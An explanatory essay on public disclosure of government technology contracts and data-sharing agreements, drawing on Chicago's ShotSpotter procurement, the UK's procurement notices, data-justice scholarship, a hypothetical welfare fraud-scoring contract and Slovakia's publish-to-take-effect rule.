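# Disclosure of technology contracts and data-sharing agreements between governments and businesses

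## What is bought, what is shared, and why disclosure is a question of justice

Governments buy algorithms and data systems from companies, and public bodies and companies pass personal data to one another. Two kinds of document govern these dealings. A procurement record is any document from a public purchase, such as a tender notice, bid evaluation, award notice, contract or amendment. A data-sharing agreement is a written arrangement that sets out which data one organisation passes to another, for what purpose and on what conditions. The people whose data and neighbourhoods are affected rarely see either kind of document. Campaigners want the documents made public for accountability, while officials and vendors (companies that sell technology or data to public bodies) often cite commercial confidentiality or security as reasons to withhold them.

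### One purchase, from tender to renewal

Chicago's police used ShotSpotter, a network of microphones and software, from 2016 until 2024. Its vendor, formerly also called ShotSpotter and now SoundThinking, says the system distinguishes gunfire from other loud noises and locates it to within 90 feet. The company's dealings with the city show most of the kinds of documents that a purchase produces.

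A buyer normally starts a purchase by publishing a tender notice, which invites bids, and a specification, which describes what it wants. For an algorithmic system, these documents are a good source for what problem officials thought they had and what accuracy or privacy they asked for. Firms then submit bids and staff score them, and buyers usually keep both the bids and the scores confidential until the award. Chicago is at this stage in its search for a successor to ShotSpotter. Nine firms have bid, including SoundThinking, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). Sharla Roberts, the city's chief procurement officer, told council members little more than that, citing confidentiality, and later wrote that the inquiries after her testimony had threatened a fair process. On 18 November 2026 the council gave her 30 days to award the contract or explain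 the delay, according to Lum's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026).

An award notice gives the winner and usually the price. The contract adds the scope, the term and any options to extend. Mayor Rahm Emanuel's administration based Chicago's 2018 contract on the vendor's deal with Louisville, Kentucky. The vendor had to cover 117.5 square miles, most of them on the South and West sides, for $65,000 per square mile a year, or about $7.6 million, according to WTTW News' *Chicago Taxpayers to Spend an Additional $4.2M* (2024). A resident who read the terms could work out what the city was paying and roughly which areas it had chosen to monitor by sound.

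Renewal was much harder to notice. The three-year, $33 million contract ran to 19 August 2021. Police asked for more time in November 2020, and in December the city exercised an option to extend the contract to August 2023, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*. An option is a right to extend that is written into the original contract, so using one needs no new tender. Residents campaigning against the system learned of the extension in August 2021, when reporters found it in city records, according to Block Club Chicago's *Activists want city to cut ties with ShotSpotter* (2021). A further extension took the total to $49 million. Jonathan Manes of the MacArthur Justice Center, who had studied the system's alerts, complained to CBS News that the city kept extending the contract "in the dark without public comment".

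In February 2024 Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had promised in his campaign to end the deal, signed two amendments to the contract. Together they added $4.2 million and moved the end date to 22 November, at a rate 13% higher per square mile. City officials told WTTW News that the mayor did not need a council vote and that the law did not require the city to let rivals bid. The city published both amendments. The larger one brought the contract's value to $53,117,770.35, according to the City of Chicago's *Modification Summary Report* (2024). The report explains the change with a stock sentence saying that the need for it was unforeseeable, that it is germane to the original contract, or that it is in the city's best interest. Officials did not have to specify which reason applied. The City of Chicago's summary of the smaller amendment uses the same sentence.

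The United Kingdom now prescribes a notice for nearly all of these moments. The Procurement Act 2023 introduced 17 notices, and GCA, a British government body that advises public buyers, sets out when each is due. The main ones are listed below.

| Stage | Notice | What a reader can learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Pipeline notice | Contracts of £2 million or more planned for the next 18 months | Yearly, from buyers expecting to spend £100 million or more |
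| Tender | Tender notice | What the buyer wants and how to bid | When bidding opens |
| Award without competition | Transparency notice | Why the buyer ran no competition | At least 8 days before the award |
| Award | Contract award notice | Who won | Before signature |
| Contract | Contract details notice | Value, dates and options; above £5 million, also the contract itself | Within 30 days; the contract usually within 90 |
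| Delivery | Payment and performance notices | Payments over £30,000; above £5 million, results against set targets | Quarterly; at least yearly |
| Amendment | Contract change notice | New value or length | Before the change |
| End | Contract termination notice | That the contract has ended | Within 30 days |

Even so, Chicago's 2020 renewal might have happened almost as quietly in Britain. A buyer there must list any option to extend in the contract details notice, but it need not publish a change notice when it uses a listed option, according to the British government's *Guidance: Contract Details Notices* (2025). A reader of the original notice would know that a renewal was possible and when it would end, but would have to keep checking whether the buyer had renewed.

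### What a data-sharing agreement contains

Suppose a city housing office passes tenants' records to a company that predicts who will fall behind with the rent. The agreement names the parties, so a tenant can learn which company holds the file. A schedule lists the data, and it matters a good deal whether it covers only payment histories or also notes about health and family. The purpose clause limits what the company may do with the data. It might allow the company to predict arrears but not to train a product for private landlords. The legal basis is the rule that permits the transfer, such as a statute or the tenant's consent, and anyone challenging the sharing will start there. A retention clause sets when the company must delete the records. Terms on onward sharing determine whether it may pass them to a subcontractor, a parent company or the police, and if those terms are loose, a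 strict purpose clause gives the tenant little protection.

In *Transparency*, the campaign group Privacy International asks for more detail than many governments give. It wants documents on any partnership between a state and a company to list the categories of people concerned, each type of personal data with its purpose, and each data source with the legal basis for using it. It also wants contracts to state when the company's staff can see the data, for instance during maintenance or customer support, and governments to publish the accompanying impact assessments, which are written studies of how a system may affect people's privacy or other rights. When the data company Palantir worked on a border-flow tool for Britain's Cabinet Office, the public contract described the people concerned only as "members of the public", and the group needed months and several information requests to find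 out what kinds of personal data were involved.

What an outsider can obtain depends largely on who the parties are. When two agencies share data, nobody buys anything, so there may be no tender or contract, and the data-sharing agreement may be the main record. When a government and a business share data, there is often a contract as well, and a freedom of information request to the government body can cover both documents. A company may process an agency's files, or an agency may buy files from a data broker, a company that sells personal data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. Agreements between two businesses are the hardest to find out about because freedom of information laws generally apply only to public bodies. A customer has to rely on privacy notices, on a personal right to ask what data a company holds about them, or on a law that requires the company to name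 who receives its data.

### The legal terms

Proactive disclosure means publishing information without anyone having to ask, as when a British buyer attaches a £6 million contract to its notice. Disclosure on request means releasing a document because someone asked for it under a freedom of information law or a personal right of access. The requests about the border-flow tool sought this kind of disclosure. Redaction means blanking out parts of a document before release. Privacy International obtained a contract between Amazon and Britain's National Health Service with most of the text redacted to protect Amazon's commercial interests. After Privacy International complained, the data protection regulator ordered partial disclosure.

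A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. This could include the settings a gunshot detector uses to distinguish pistol shots from fireworks, but not a fee the city has already published. A public interest test is a legal weighing of disclosure's benefits against its harms. For example, an official who receives a request for the exact position of every microphone would weigh residents' interest in knowing the locations against the risk of sabotage.

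### From clean contracts to data justice

The older argument for disclosing contracts is about money. In 2014 the World Wide Web Foundation announced the *Open Contracting Data Standard*, a common format for publishing contract data, and said it would show how governments spend trillions of dollars. More than 50 governments now use the format. *The Open Contracting Data Standard*, by the Open Contracting Partnership, lists four needs the format serves: better value for money, a level playing field for suppliers, deterring fraud and corruption, and tracking public services.

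By that measure, Chicago's larger 2024 amendment is respectable. It lists the sum, the fund it came from and the new total, and shows that the vendor had to declare any family ties to elected officials and department heads. But none of its seven clauses concerns the people who live where the microphones are installed. Most of what is known about them comes from other records. The MacArthur Justice Center reviewed two years of data and counted more than 40,000 deployments after which officers filed no report of any kind, and its lawyers argued that the errors, in a system used mainly in Black and Latino communities, fed "racialized patterns of overpolicing", according to Block Club Chicago. The city's inspector general found evidence of a gun crime after fewer than one in ten alerts. The company has long defended the system, saying it speeds help to people with gunshot wounds. An auditor can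 approve the contract as honest and competitively priced without considering any of this evidence.

Data justice starts with those residents. It is the study of how collecting and using data distributes power, benefit, harm and visibility among people, and of what fairness requires. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work on data ethics as dealing mainly with privacy, individual rights, efficiency and security, and tending to look for technical fixes. Researchers at Cardiff and Tilburg then linked the subject to inequality and discrimination.

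Linnet Taylor's *What is data justice?* (2017) proposes three pillars. According to a Royal Roads University library guide, Taylor defines data justice as fairness in how people are "made visible, represented, and treated" through the digital data they produce. The first pillar, visibility, covers both a right to representation through data and a right to informational privacy. The second, engagement with technology, includes the freedom to stay out of it and out of commercial databases. The third, non-discrimination, includes a right to identify and challenge bias in decisions made with data. Secrecy hinders all three, most plainly the second, because people can hardly decline a system they have never heard of. *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* (Taylor, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) revises the scheme for AI, adding benchmarks that include contestability and accountability.

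The most practical version is a guide for policymakers that the Alan Turing Institute in London wrote for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body. In it Leslie, Katell and colleagues (*Data Justice in Practice*, 2022) decline to define data justice and offer six pillars as prompts for reflection:

- Power: who controls the collection and use of data, and in whose interest.
- Equity: whether anyone should acquire the data at all, since a flawless system can still serve an oppressive end.
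- Access: who gets the benefits of data, and who can find out about its harms.
- Identity: how categories mislabel people or erase them.
- Participation: whether affected communities help to set the direction from the start. Refusing to take part counts as participation too.
- Knowledge: whether lived experience has standing beside technical expertise.

The guide's discussion of power distinguishes getting someone to do something from setting the options open to them, which it calls agenda-setting power. Chicago's early renewal is a fair example. Residents were preparing to argue about a contract due to expire in August 2021, but the city had already renewed it in December 2020.

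The guide treats transparency as part of access and divides it into three kinds. Process transparency means outsiders can review how a system was designed, built and used. Outcome transparency means people learn, in plain language, where a system is used and why it produced a given result, so they can contest it. Professional and institutional transparency means a project identifies the team members responsible at each stage and holds them to standards of conduct as trustees of the public interest. Procurement records mostly help with process transparency. A resident may learn from a contract where a system is located and who signed for it, but not why a patrol car came to their door on a particular night.

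Leslie and colleagues also ask policymakers something a financial audit could leave out, which is whether assessments of the social and ethical effects of acquiring and using the data have "been made public". If not, they ask what law would let affected communities demand them and obtain a remedy. The two traditions differ over what counts as a complete file, but they overlap. The open contracting standard has a place for information on public hearings, and the price per square mile interests a taxpayer as well as a neighbour.

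Publication does not guarantee influence, either. *Open data meets data justice* (Santoro, Chandrasekhar and Milan, 2026) separates "vision", the public's sight of what government does, from "voice", its power to hold government to account and affect decisions. It argues that officials shape what the public sees by choosing what to open, and that firms are often better placed than citizens to use what is opened. The paper is about government datasets, but the point also applies to contracts. Chicago's records revealed the 2020 extension eight months after the city had agreed to it. Voice came later, through an election. Johnson won office in 2023 on a promise to end the contract, but then carried out one extension that his predecessor had agreed and signed two more himself.

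## The arguments for disclosure and for confidentiality

Campaigners may want a contract published for different reasons, and each reason supports releasing different information. Concern about taxpayers' money is a reason to release the price, while concern about false accusations is a reason to release error rates. Objections to disclosure also apply to particular pieces of information. Fraudsters might exploit a list of the facts that a scoring tool uses, but knowing the annual fee would not help them.

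### The case for disclosure

A government spends public money and exercises power on the public's behalf, so it owes the public an account of what it does, even when it hires a company to do part of the work. Privacy International holds this view and wants openness at every step, from the tender to the results. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) makes the argument in economic terms, treating officials and the firms that build systems for them as agents and the public as their principal. Agents may have interests of their own, such as saving effort or hiding a mistake, and a principal who cannot see the work cannot tell an honest reason for secrecy from a self-serving one. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) adds that companies now do work that governments used to do, including work on voting systems, while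 using trade secret law to avoid the openness that people expect of a government.

Officials can reply that auditors and legislators can already read contracts on the public's behalf without exposing them to rivals or fraudsters. This is a good reply where those overseers do the job. Sinha (2025) doubts that they do, arguing in *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose* that executives have gained power at the expense of legislatures and that administrators rely too readily on vendors' expertise. In Chicago, the mayor could extend the ShotSpotter contract in 2024 without a council vote.

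People whom a system has wrongly flagged also need disclosure to appeal effectively. A right of appeal is useless to people who do not know that a system influenced the decision, and of little use to those who do not know how it did. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) gives the example of Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant who challenged the state's use of COMPAS in sentencing. COMPAS is software that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Wisconsin bars judges from treating gender as a sentencing factor. The state said that the software compared each offender with others of the same gender, but the courts could not establish how it used gender. In 2017 the US Solicitor General advised the Supreme Court not to take the case, partly because "it is unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender", and the court declined to hear it.

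A sceptic might answer that a published contract would hardly have helped Loomis. Someone in his position needs notice that a tool was used, an explanation of which facts counted, and a way to appeal, and a procurement file provides none of these. *The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends that contracts include a template for telling the public when and where a tool is in use, and a "decision boundary" setting out what the tool may inform and what it must not determine. But a claimant who receives an individual notice cannot tell from it whether the office flags people like her three times as often as others. Such a pattern shows up only across many cases, and usually a lawyer, journalist or researcher has to find it.

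Secrecy can also cost the buyer money. A vendor with forty city customers knows what all forty pay, while each city knows only its own price. The vendor can charge each city the most it will pay, and a city may never learn that another negotiated a shorter notice period or free access to its own data. This is why open-contracting campaigners promise better value for money, and Chicago made similar use of another city's terms when it modelled its 2018 contract on Louisville's. But publication also lets vendors see one another's prices, which may make it easier for them to settle on a common one. Slovakia's experience of publishing contracts helps to assess this risk. A vendor may also refuse one city a discount if every other city will then demand it. Disclosure helps less where there are few vendors, and Sinha notes that only a handful qualify for the largest government data projects. A city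 that discovers it is overpaying may have no other vendor to choose.

Mulligan and Bamberger's main argument is that when a US federal agency buys a predictive system, the vendor makes policy choices that nobody has to defend in public. The vendor must choose what the system predicts, which data it learns from, how confident it must be before it flags someone, and whether a missed case is worse than a false alarm. When an agency makes choices like these by regulation, it generally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. The statute that imposes those duties exempts contracts. Purchasing rules protect other things, such as price and fair bidding, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge an award.

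Mulligan and Bamberger support this with a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent records requests about six algorithmic programs used by 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail on how the developers had built it. Most of the agencies had no access to the algorithm themselves, and most had no record of what problem the model was supposed to address or how they would measure success.

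The same findings are a problem for the view that disclosure is the remedy, because an agency cannot release information it never obtained. Agencies also tend to publish contracts after signing them, which is late for a debate about whether to buy. Mulligan and Bamberger accept this and want deliberation before the purchase, with technical help from a central government team, impact assessments and what they call contestable design, meaning systems that expose the value judgements built into them and let staff intervene. Holding hearings on every software setting would keep an agency from buying much, so they reserve the full process for choices that limit the agency's later options or favour some values over others. Some purchases would still escape this process. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* asks how local governments can review AI proposals that may bypass the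 conventional tender process.

Writers on data justice start from an imbalance of information that exists before any contract is signed. A benefits office and its supplier know a claimant's income, address and family circumstances, while the claimant may not know the supplier's name. Keeping the contract secret widens this imbalance and can also hide who is setting policy. According to Sinha, governments could have met the aims of their digital identity schemes with designs that protect privacy, but many bought systems that exclude people and enable surveillance because vendors had defined what such a system should be.

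Publication could widen the gap between firms and citizens, since firms are often better placed to use what governments release. Santoro and colleagues attribute this partly to citizens' lack of skills and describe attempts to help, including Chemicals in the Creek, a Massachusetts project that turned official data on breaches of water regulations into physical displays. People can understand such displays without reading a database, but they cost money to make, and publication rules rarely come with a budget for interpreting the data.

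### The case for confidentiality

The commercial objection to disclosure is that if a government publishes how a product works, rivals can copy it without the heavy expense of developing it, and charge less. According to this argument, companies will then invest less or keep their best products out of public tenders, and governments will get fewer and worse bids. Vendors often make this argument, officials make it on their behalf, and freedom of information laws commonly allow for it.

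Cofone and Strandburg reply that whether a company needs secrecy to recover its investment depends on what the government bought. If an agency commissions a custom system, the company can include the cost of innovation in its price, so it does not need secrecy. If an agency's own staff build the system, the public has paid for everything and the argument fails. The argument has some force when an agency buys a product that is wholly or mostly off the shelf, because the company is counting on later sales. Even then, a head start, copyright or a patent may protect the company well enough. Cofone and Strandburg also observe that trade secrecy normally lasts only until a competitor works out the secret or discovers it independently. A scoring system that runs out of sight inside one agency may be nearly impossible to reverse-engineer, so its secrets can last longer than trade secrecy law was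 meant to allow.

This argument seems right about design but is less helpful on whether vendors would walk away. That depends largely on when they learn the disclosure terms. Bidders can all decide on the same footing if the agency states in the tender notice what it will publish, but they have a fair grievance if it promises secrecy and later reverses itself. The distinction between bespoke and off-the-shelf products is also easy to blur, since a vendor can describe nearly anything as an adaptation of something it already sells.

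The fear of gaming has more to do with the people being scored. If they learn what a system looks for, they can change their answers and make its predictions worthless. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) warns that gamed rules can produce arbitrarily bad decisions, as when a lender's loans are overwhelmed by fraud. Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, say the US credit-scoring company Fair Isaac keeps its exact formula secret to prevent gaming. Gaming does happen in practice. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who organised online to outwit the company's system, and on Uber's repeated changes to stop them.

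Officials invoke gaming far more widely than that evidence supports. New York City's school authorities have cited both gaming and trade secrecy to avoid explaining to families how an admissions system combines priority rules with random lottery numbers. Cofone and Strandburg, who first set out their analysis in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), argue that a disclosure seriously increases gaming only if four conditions all hold:

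1. The system relies on a stand-in that only loosely tracks what officials really want to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than they stand to gain.
4. The change improves their result without making them any more deserving of it.

A borrower who pays off a debt after learning that debt lowers a credit score is not gaming the score. Secrecy is also a weak defence against gaming, because people learn the rules from experience or from one another. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* proposes building rules that stay reliable when people respond to them. In a mathematical model by Wang and colleagues, publishing the rule can make a firm's predictions more accurate, although the people it scores do not always benefit.

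Published designs could also help attackers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which covers the most advanced AI models, accepts that transparency can reveal vulnerabilities but rejects "security through obscurity", the hope that a system is safe as long as nobody knows how it works. It recommends that people who find flaws report them responsibly so that developers can fix them, and says that general descriptions of risk can be published without harm. These arguments do not justify publishing passwords or network diagrams. Spanish courts considered both commercial and security objections in a dispute over the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for an electricity discount.

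Officials also complain about the work of disclosure, since someone has to find the documents, consult the vendor, black out personal details and defend the result. They worry, too, that advisers will stop writing frank opinions if strangers might read them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that demands for transparency encourage experts to invent respectable reasons for the record. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, sees a worse possibility, that experts stay honest but act only on reasons outsiders can follow, and so lose much of the benefit of their expertise. For example, staff who score bids for a government contract might choose the cheapest because price is the easiest thing to defend.

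The risk of chilling candid advice is a serious argument for protecting draft advice, and perhaps the notes of individual scorers for a while. It gives little protection to a signed contract, which records what two parties agreed rather than what an adviser privately thought. Brauneis and Goodman's findings also suggest that many agencies put little of their deliberation in writing, which leaves little for disclosure to chill. Some of the workload of disclosure comes from poor organisation. Privacy International's requests about Huawei surveillance cameras in the French city of Valenciennes were passed around for months because nobody was responsible for answering them. An agency can also avoid much of the later redaction by drafting a contract for publication, with the sensitive parts in a separate annex.

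Some critics of transparency are not trying to protect vendors or officials. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question the assumption that people who can see a system will understand it, and that understanding it allows them to govern it. An organisation can bury the important page under thousands of others. Even complete source code and training data give only a snapshot of a system that changes with use. Individuals also have to find and interpret the information, which takes time they may not have. Exposure relies on shame, which has little effect on those who can endure it; data brokers have so far survived plenty of criticism. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people, institutions and practices around a system as well as its inner workings. For a fraud-scoring tool, this would mean studying what investigators do with a high score, which cannot be learned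 from its code.

In *“Transparency-Washing” in the Digital Age*, Zalnieriute (2021) examines initiatives by IBM, Google and Facebook and argues that technology companies promote transparency because it directs attention to "procedural micro-issues" and away from their concentrated power. An agency could do the same by publishing a 200-page contract while treating the decision to score poor people as settled. Critics have made a similar complaint about public registers of algorithms.

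The California report responds to the objection by arguing that public disclosure makes accountability much more likely, because governments, journalists, civil society and researchers can all act on it. This is plausible where such people exist. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, and a small town with no local newspaper may not have one. Zalnieriute's examples also differ from procurement because the companies chose what to reveal about themselves, whereas a publication law can compel a vendor to reveal terms it would prefer to hide. Both critiques are reasons to ask, before publishing something, who will read it and what they could then do, but neither is an argument for keeping contracts secret.

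### Positions in between

Most practical proposals limit what is released, to whom, or when. The most familiar is reasoned redaction, in which the agency has to justify each cut. Its weakness is that the party who wants secrecy usually proposes the cuts, so its effectiveness depends heavily on whether someone independent can reverse them.

Delayed release suits information that is sensitive only for a while. Bids are an example, since a bidder who could read its rivals' bids before the deadline would adjust its price. After the award, this reason for secrecy largely disappears. A delay needs a fixed end date that falls before the next decision.

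An agency can also show material to an auditor, regulator or court that must keep it confidential. This addresses most concerns about gaming and copying, but the public has to trust an inspector whose evidence it cannot see. The inspector needs enough access to deserve that trust. In Paraguay, according to Privacy International, the authorities made electronic voting machines available for auditing but did not open the source code or hardware.

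Cofone and Strandburg favour different tiers of disclosure for different readers, because the people a system scores, the general public and commercial competitors want different information and would use it differently. Under their scheme, an agency first discloses facts that nobody can game or copy, above all how often the system errs and for which groups. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, the law presumes that the agency should disclose more unless it can justify further secrecy. This usefully stops officials from ending the discussion by claiming a trade secret, but it assumes that someone has measured the errors.

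Privacy International's safeguards for partnerships between states and companies are more demanding. The group wants governments to publish all the documents, including contracts, data-sharing agreements and impact assessments. Governments would submit state secrets in confidence to an independent body that could require changes. Officials would have to strictly justify every redaction, and an independent body could review it. Authorities would keep an up-to-date public record of the surveillance technologies they use, with their purpose, coverage and risks. Each partnership would have a named person responsible for answering questions, backed by a law on access to information.

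Privacy International's most contentious demand is that companies waive commercial confidentiality and let any third party audit their technology, with the information open to public scrutiny before the government signs. A company selling a standard product would have to open it to competitors for the chance to win one customer, and some would surely decline. Privacy International allows an exception for serious commercial harm, in which case an oversight body bound by confidentiality would get full access instead. Vendors would probably claim this exception routinely, so the safeguard would depend on the body's staff, budget and willingness to say no.

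### An invented contract for £10 million

Suppose a British benefits agency signs a five-year, £10 million contract for a tool that scores welfare claims for fraud risk. The agency handles 400,000 claims a year. The tool scores each claim from 0 to 100, and staff suspend payment and investigate when the score exceeds 70. The company already sells a similar product to insurers. The agency pays £6 million to license it, £3 million to adapt it to welfare claims and £1 million for support.

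The total price should be public from the start, because taxpayers pay it and competitors can't learn from it how the tool works. Britain's procurement rules already require this.

Deciding whether to disclose unit prices is harder. The licence works out at £3 per claim, and the agency should publish that figure with the award because other agencies need it to bargain well. The company has a better case for protecting the daily rates and profit margin behind the £3 million of adaptation work. Competitors could use them to coordinate their own rates, and taxpayers would learn little from them beyond what the total already shows. The agency could give them to its auditors immediately and publish them a year after the work ends.

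Each input variable needs to be checked separately against the four conditions for gaming. Suppose the tool considers a claimant's age, any past overpayments, mismatches between declared earnings and tax records, and the hour at which the claimant submitted the form. The first three can be public, because nobody can change their age or history, and an employee can remove a mismatch mainly by declaring the right earnings, which is what the agency wants. The gaming objection holds for the hour, because a fraudster can easily file at noon instead of midnight and still commit fraud. Only the auditor should see that variable, and the auditor should also ask why such weak evidence is affecting anyone's income. If the company objects that the list is a trade secret, the agency can point out that it paid for the adaptation. The company has a stronger claim to secrecy over the exact weights inside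 the licensed insurance product, which an auditor or a court could examine in confidence.

Mulligan and Bamberger's argument is a decisive reason to disclose the risk threshold. Suppose 8,000 of the year's claims are fraudulent. With the threshold at 70, the tool flags 20,000 claims, 5,000 of them fraudulent and 15,000 honest. At 60, it would flag 40,000, 6,500 of them fraudulent and 33,500 honest. Lowering the threshold would therefore catch 1,500 more frauds but suspend payment on 18,500 more honest claims, or about 12 for each extra fraud. Engineering expertise cannot determine whether that trade-off is worthwhile. The agency should publish the threshold and these estimates before it switches the tool on, while people can still argue about them. Claimants could make little use of the threshold without seeing their own scores.

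Error rates by group should be public too. Suppose single parents make 60,000 of the honest claims and the tool flags 5,400 of them (9%), while it flags 9,600 of the other 332,000 (about 2.9%). Publishing those percentages would not help a fraudster avoid detection or a competitor build a product, but a single parent whose payments have stopped could take them to a lawyer. Under Cofone and Strandburg's scheme, a gap this wide would oblige the agency to explain itself or release more. The agency learns whether a claim was honest only by investigating it, so to measure these rates it must also check a random sample of the claims the tool did not flag. The contract has to require those checks, or the agency will have no error rates to release when someone later requests them.

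The imbalance of power is the decisive reason to disclose data flows. Claimants have to hand over their records to eat, so they should be able to find out where the records come from, who receives them, for what purpose and until when. Suppose a clause lets the company use claim histories to improve its insurance product. The company may call this a confidential business plan, but claimants had no real chance to refuse this use of their data. *The urban right to AI* recommends that contracts restrict such secondary uses, and publishing the contract would let claimants check whether it does.

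Most of the security design should stay secret. A network map or a list of administrator accounts would help an intruder but not a claimant. The agency can publish the security standard the company must meet, the date of the last independent test and whether the company has fixed any serious faults. Security testers and the oversight body would see the rest.

The exit terms should be public from the day the contract is signed. Suppose the contract renews automatically unless the agency gives a year's notice, and the company charges £800,000 to hand over the case histories. A competitor needs to know the charge to prepare a realistic bid, and the agency's council of claimants, if it has one, needs to know the notice date so it can campaign before then. The company might prefer to keep both terms confidential, but mainly because they make customers reluctant to leave. Ananny and Crawford object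 that people can see a system without being able to change it, and this objection is strongest when the notice date has already passed.

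## Slovakia's rule that a contract must be published to take effect

In Slovakia, most written contracts that involve public money or property have no legal effect until the text is published online. Parliament passed the rule in December 2010, and it came into force on 1 January 2011. Officials who don't publish a contract risk losing it, which gives them and their supplier a strong reason to comply.

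Until then, Slovaks had relied mainly on requests under a freedom of information act of 2000, so they had to suspect that a contract existed before they could ask for it. *Open Contracting and Procurement in Slovakia* (Clare, Sangokoya and colleagues, 2016) describes how badly this could work. In 2007 the construction ministry advertised a contract for legal and publicity work on a notice board. The only bidder, a consortium of companies with clear connections to a governing party, won a deal worth €120 million over nine years. A news outlet found out nearly a year later. The minister cancelled the contract in 2009, after the ministry had paid up to €12 million. Meanwhile, the towns of Šaľa and Martin had begun putting their contracts and receipts online, and the justice minister cited them to parliament as proof that publication caused no problems.

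### How the rule works

Slovakia's constitutional court quoted the provision in full in *Uznesenie Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky PL. ÚS 94/2011-20* (2011). A contract takes effect on the day after publication, unless the parties agree on a later date. If nobody publishes it within three months of its conclusion, the law treats it as never concluded. For example, if a city signs a contract for street cameras on 1 March and publishes it on 10 March, the contract takes effect on 11 March. If the contract is still unpublished in June, the city has no contract, and a supplier who has already put up the cameras has no agreed price to claim.

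Contracts to deal with an immediate danger to life, health, property or the environment take effect without publication. Clauses containing information that the freedom of information act protects do too, so a buyer can redact a genuine trade secret without stopping the contract from taking effect.

The same act, published in the official collection of laws (Zbierka zákonov) as *Zákon o slobodnom prístupe k informáciám* (2000), lists the contracts covered. In the version in force from December 2025, nearly all public bodies must send their contracts to a central register run by the Government Office, and each contract must stay online for as long as its obligations last and for at least ten years. There is no minimum value. In 2015, Gabriel Šipoš, the director of Transparency International Slovakia, wrote for the Open Society Foundations that almost half of the published contracts had only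 a nominal value, because they were amendments, framework agreements or barter deals. In Slovakia, amendments like Chicago's two from 2024 would have had to be published before the vendor could rely on them.

The original law had seven exemptions (Zbierka zákonov, 2010), and within a year there were 20. Many are of little interest here, such as those for employment contracts, minting coins and artistic performances. Others cover much of the technology that worries campaigners. Contracts of the two intelligence services are exempt, as are contracts for the criminal police, border guarding, and police work against terrorism and organised crime. Face recognition software for detectives could therefore be exempt, but the same software for a city swimming pool would not be. State-owned companies need to publish only a notice of contracts in their ordinary line of business, not the text.

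Even when the rule fully covers a contract, the parties may leave technical templates, manuals, drawings, project documentation, models and the method of calculating unit prices out of the published version. A road contract without these documents still contains most of what matters to a reader, but a scoring system's project documentation may be the only written record of what the system predicts and from which data. The definition of a covered contract also depends on public money and property, so an agreement between two agencies to exchange personal data for free may not be covered.

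In April 2011, 37 members of parliament challenged the rule in the constitutional court. They supported publication but objected to the penalty, because both parties lose the contract even though only the public body has a duty to publish it. A ministry that regretted a deal could escape it by not publishing the contract for three months. The supplier might then struggle to claim damages, because legally there would never have been a contract to breach. The members suggested fining the public body instead.

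The law gives suppliers some protection by letting them submit a contract to the state's Commercial Bulletin if it is not online within seven days. The members who brought the court challenge thought this inadequate because a company that has done nothing wrong must keep checking on its customer. That burden seems modest for a firm with a large contract but significant for a village plumber. A fine for not publishing would be fairer to the plumber, but a ministry would pay it with public money and could regard it as the price of secrecy. The members withdrew their challenge three weeks later, and the court closed the case without ruling on the argument.

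### The Czech and Polish registers

The Czech Republic opened a similar register on 1 July 2016 and made publication a condition of legal effect a year later. The penalty is similar to Slovakia's, in that an unpublished contract is void from the start, according to epravo.cz's *Seznamte se, registr smluv* (2024). Two years after the register opened, Karlický, Kraus and Hořejš (2018), in *Dva roky s registrem smluv*, counted 1.3 million contracts and complained of many attempts to severely weaken the law. The register now holds more than nine million contracts from over 13,000 public bodies and gains about 90,000 a month, according to *Registru smluv je 10 let* (2026), a press release from DIA, the Czech digital agency.

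Czech buyers and suppliers can publish a contract and still comply while withholding the price, by classifying it as a trade secret. The epravo.cz article *Zveřejňování ceny, obchodní tajemství a obcházení zákona o registru smluv* calls this the most common way of concealing the price. Giving the supplier's side, the law firm bnt says a company has a commercial interest in keeping its individual prices from competitors and other customers. Voiding unpublished contracts is an effective way to get documents online, but someone still has to check what the parties have redacted.

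Poland opened a central register of contracts on 1 July 2026. Public bodies must publish information about their contracts in it, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nowy rejestr od 1 lipca. Każdy będzie mógł zobaczyć wydatki urzędników* (2026). After about six weeks, the register covered 21 billion złoty of spending, according to Batko-Tołuć's *Dzięki centralnemu rejestrowi umów wiemy, jak wydano 21 mld zł* (2026). Batko-Tołuć supports the register and says the campaign for it took 14 years. A lobbyist for local governments had called the bill "the law on universal exhibitionism".

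### Readers, bidders and prices in Slovakia

Šipoš, Samuel Spáč and Martin Kollárik evaluated the first four years of the rule for Transparency International Slovakia in *Not in Force Until Published Online* (2015). Central authorities had published more than 780,000 contracts and municipalities more than a million, according to the summary in the Center for Global Development's *Learning from Slovakia's Experience of Contract Publication* (2015). The central register cost €20,000 to build.

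About 480,000 adults, more than one in ten, said they had looked at a public contract or receipt online since 2011. Clare and colleagues put the number of heavy users, who had checked at least five documents, at 90,000. Before the reform, they report, fewer than 5% of citizens had used the freedom of information act to request anything from a public agency. Mentions of procurement in the mainstream media rose by about a quarter, from 1,398 in 2007–2010 to 1,765 in 2011–2014. Journalists found that a hospital scanner had cost twice the normal price and had come from a shell company linked to a senior politician. Officials cancelled contracts for seafood, cognac and luxury cars after reporters noticed them.

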